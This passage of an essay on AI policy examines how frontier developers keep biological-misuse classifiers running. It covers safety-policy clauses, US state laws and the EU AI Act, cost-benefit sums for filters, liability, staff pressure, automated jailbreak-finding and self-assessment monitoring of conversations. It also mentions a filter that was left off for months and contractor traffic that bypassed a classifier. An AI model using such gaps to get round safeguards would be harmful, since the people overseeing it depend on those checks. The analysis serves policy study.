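OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for biology. Open-weight models that refuse few dangerous questions were available throughout 2025 and 2026, yet OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra stricter biology rules than its predecessor. OpenAI may not have considered those models capable enough to count. Or the requirement to announce weaker protection against biological weapons may have deterred it, because the announcement would be very embarrassing.

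Anthropic's equivalent clause grew broader. The 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, quotes a footnote that applied to any developer about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also press the US government to regulate.

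Before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if rivals did not match it. For the most demanding safeguards, it now begins with a lower standard and raises it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a serious effort to match any competitor whose protection is more effective at a similar cost. That promise could raise standards, but only if another company adopts more effective protection first.

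### Laws that hold companies to their own documents

Since 2025, governments have begun turning voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the Californian and New York requirements, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers | Requires a classifier? |
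|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | No, though the code of practice gives filtering as an example |

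The American laws leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. Under SB 53, a company that writes a biological classifier into its framework has to run one, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The company can still drop this commitment by amending the framework, but it has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The legal force of a promise also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law. SB 53 partly closes this gap by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that knowingly switched off its filter while still advertising it could violate that prohibition. An exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect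 a company that made an honest mistake, as Anthropic seems to have done with its contractors' traffic.

When a company has a legal duty to follow its own framework, a regulator can enforce every specific promise in it. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer "appropriate safeguards" to "a classifier that blocks 95% of test attacks", and the vaguer wording weakens the duty.

The American fines are small compared with the cost of running classifiers. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California up to $1 million per violation. If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models and 1% of that on classifiers, switching them off would save $100 million a year, though the publicity would hurt the company far more than a single fine.

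The EU's penalties are much larger. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. But the Commission would have to show that the provider had failed in its duty to manage systemic risk, and the provider could argue that it had met that duty without a classifier.

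Audits may do more than fines to keep a filter working. The incident reports mostly depend on someone noticing a harm or loss of control, and a filter that is silently off for eleven months produces neither. An auditor could find such a gap by comparing a company's written promises with its live systems, if those promises are specific enough to check.

### When a filter is worth its cost

Supporters of early action can put their argument as a simple sum. If a filter costs $C$ a year and the catastrophe it guards against would do harm $H$, the filter pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe, $\Delta p$, by enough:

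$$\Delta p \times H > C \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta p > \frac{C}{H}$$

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which suggests a rough size for $H$. Suppose $H$ is $200 billion and the company again spends $10 billion a year running its models. The three filter costs below correspond to the first Constitutional Classifiers, Amodei's January 2026 figure for some models, and Anthropic's estimate for its newest design.

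| Filter's share of running costs | Yearly cost, $C$ | Break-even cut in the yearly chance, $C/H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | $2.37 billion | 1.2%, or about 1 in 84 |
| 5% | $500 million | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |
| 1% | $100 million | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

The hard part is estimating $\Delta p$, which depends on the yearly chance that somebody makes a serious attempt, how much an unfiltered model would add to their chance of success, and how much of that extra risk the filter removes after accounting for jailbreaks and rival models. Reasonable people could estimate these numbers very differently.

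| Invented estimates | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious attempt | 20% | 2% |
| Added chance of success with an unfiltered model | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Share of the added risk that the filter removes | 50% | 20% |
| Cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |
| Value of the filter per year | $1 billion | $4 million |

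If the filter costs $100 million, it is worth $1 billion to the worried person and $4 million to the sceptic. Their estimates of $\Delta p$ differ by a factor of 250, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of ten.

More research would not easily bring them to agree. No experiment can measure how often people will attempt an attack. A laboratory trial can measure only how much a model helps, and the sceptic's half a percentage point is too small for a trial of realistic size to detect. Detecting a rise from 6.6% (the success rate of unaided novices in the Active Site trial) to 7.1% would take roughly 40,000 people in each group.

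The size of the harm is just as open to dispute. At $10 million per life, a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage. With that value for $H$, a $100 million filter breaks even at 1 in 100,000, and the sceptic should want it too. But if the filter also delays $1 billion of medical research a year, the break-even point rises to about 1 in 9,000, and the sceptic can object again.

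The calculation still shows how much the filter's cost matters. At 23.7% of running costs, even the worried person would have rejected the filter, because it had to cut the yearly chance by 1.2% to justify its cost and they expected a cut of only 0.5%. At 5% of running costs, they would accept it. Making classifiers cheaper can therefore settle some disagreements that better evidence about the danger cannot.

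### Liability, staff and reputation

If lawsuits could recover at most $20 billion from a company, a purely selfish owner would use that figure for $H$ instead of the full harm. To break even, a $100 million filter would then have to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. That equals the worried person's estimate, so even an owner who shared those fears would have no clear financial reason to keep the filter.

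Fear of liability is too weak to keep a filter in place on its own, but a published policy strengthens that fear. A company that had identified the danger in writing, described the safeguard and then removed it would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even when they comply with AI legislation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is vital but not sufficient. No court has considered a missing classifier in a case about biological harm.

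Employees can act before any harm gives someone grounds to sue. In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create biological weapons, according to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic has since expanded the channels staff can use to report possible breaches of its policy. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to limits on sensitive information.

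Recruitment extends this pressure to other companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which could mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

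Staff pressure to maintain safeguards can also weaken when people leave. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before its stock market debut, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day. A resignation draws attention to a problem once, but the person who resigned can no longer object at launch meetings. However, Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and said it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

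### Maintaining a filter when nothing happens

A prevented attack leaves nothing to see, so a company that wants to keep its filter working well has to produce its own evidence.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced in place of some firm commitments. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run on its biological classifiers between April and September. The goal led to work on a safeguard that no incident had prompted, even though there was no penalty for missing it. However, Anthropic graded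 the result itself and could have dropped the goal with few consequences.

New monitoring methods can also reveal hidden misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes having Claude judge the safety of each conversation after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. That is far too many to block automatically, but manageable if a priority score determines which flagged conversations people read first. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

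Such reviews depend on someone keeping the conversations, which many customers resist. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives customers a reason to accept monitoring for their own protection, since attackers have stolen businesses' login details and used their accounts. This reason is more persuasive than a hypothetical epidemic because the harm has already happened to customers.

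Outsiders with real access could provide another check. Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". SecureBio tests biological safeguards, so its staff may ask whether the classifier covers every route to the model, which Anthropic failed to ask about its contractors. But Anthropic chose to invite these evaluators, and no law yet requires it to keep them.

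### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics think these measures serve the companies more than the public. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release without special protection also advertises how powerful it is. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, and its shares may rise when it promises to be careful. The promised precautions can also have little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because its other research continues. He thinks the true figure is probably slightly higher.

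Amodei concedes part of this charge, since his strategy openly relies on "market-like forces" to spread good practice. A filter can be useful even if the company's motive is selfish, and advertising seems an unlikely motive for the wide filter on Fable 5, which irritated customers and lowered the model's benchmark scores. The more serious problem is that customers can see that a company has announced a classifier but not how much misuse it catches, so the company gains little extra reputation by making the classifier good. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's standards are too low to justify the race it encourages, so copying them would not make the industry safe.

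A different accusation is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November proposals. In biology, the argument would be that Anthropic and OpenAI already have classifiers, trained reviewers and vetted-access programmes, so a law requiring them would cost these companies almost nothing extra, while a smaller rival would have to build them all. Open-weight developers would be worst off, because they cannot make anyone who downloads a model run its filter. Such a law, justified as a way to prevent an attack that has never happened, could remove the cheapest competition.

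The laws passed so far don't fit this description well. None requires a classifier, and New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei also takes positions that a company seeking protection would normally resist. He wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, including Anthropic's, and opposes both a broad ban on stricter state laws and any weakening of liability. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had asked for mandatory testing for risks including biological weapons.

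Mandatory testing could still favour large companies, which can spread its fixed cost over more customers. Lawmakers could reduce that advantage by paying for the tests and by basing the requirement on what a model can do, so that small developers with weak models are exempt. The conflict between safety and competition is harder to avoid for open-weight models. Allowing the release of a model that could help a novice cause an epidemic, without any lasting safeguard, would defeat the purpose of filtering other models, but blocking a model that couldn't would suppress a useful competitor for no benefit. The tests available in 2026 often can't be used to distinguish these cases.
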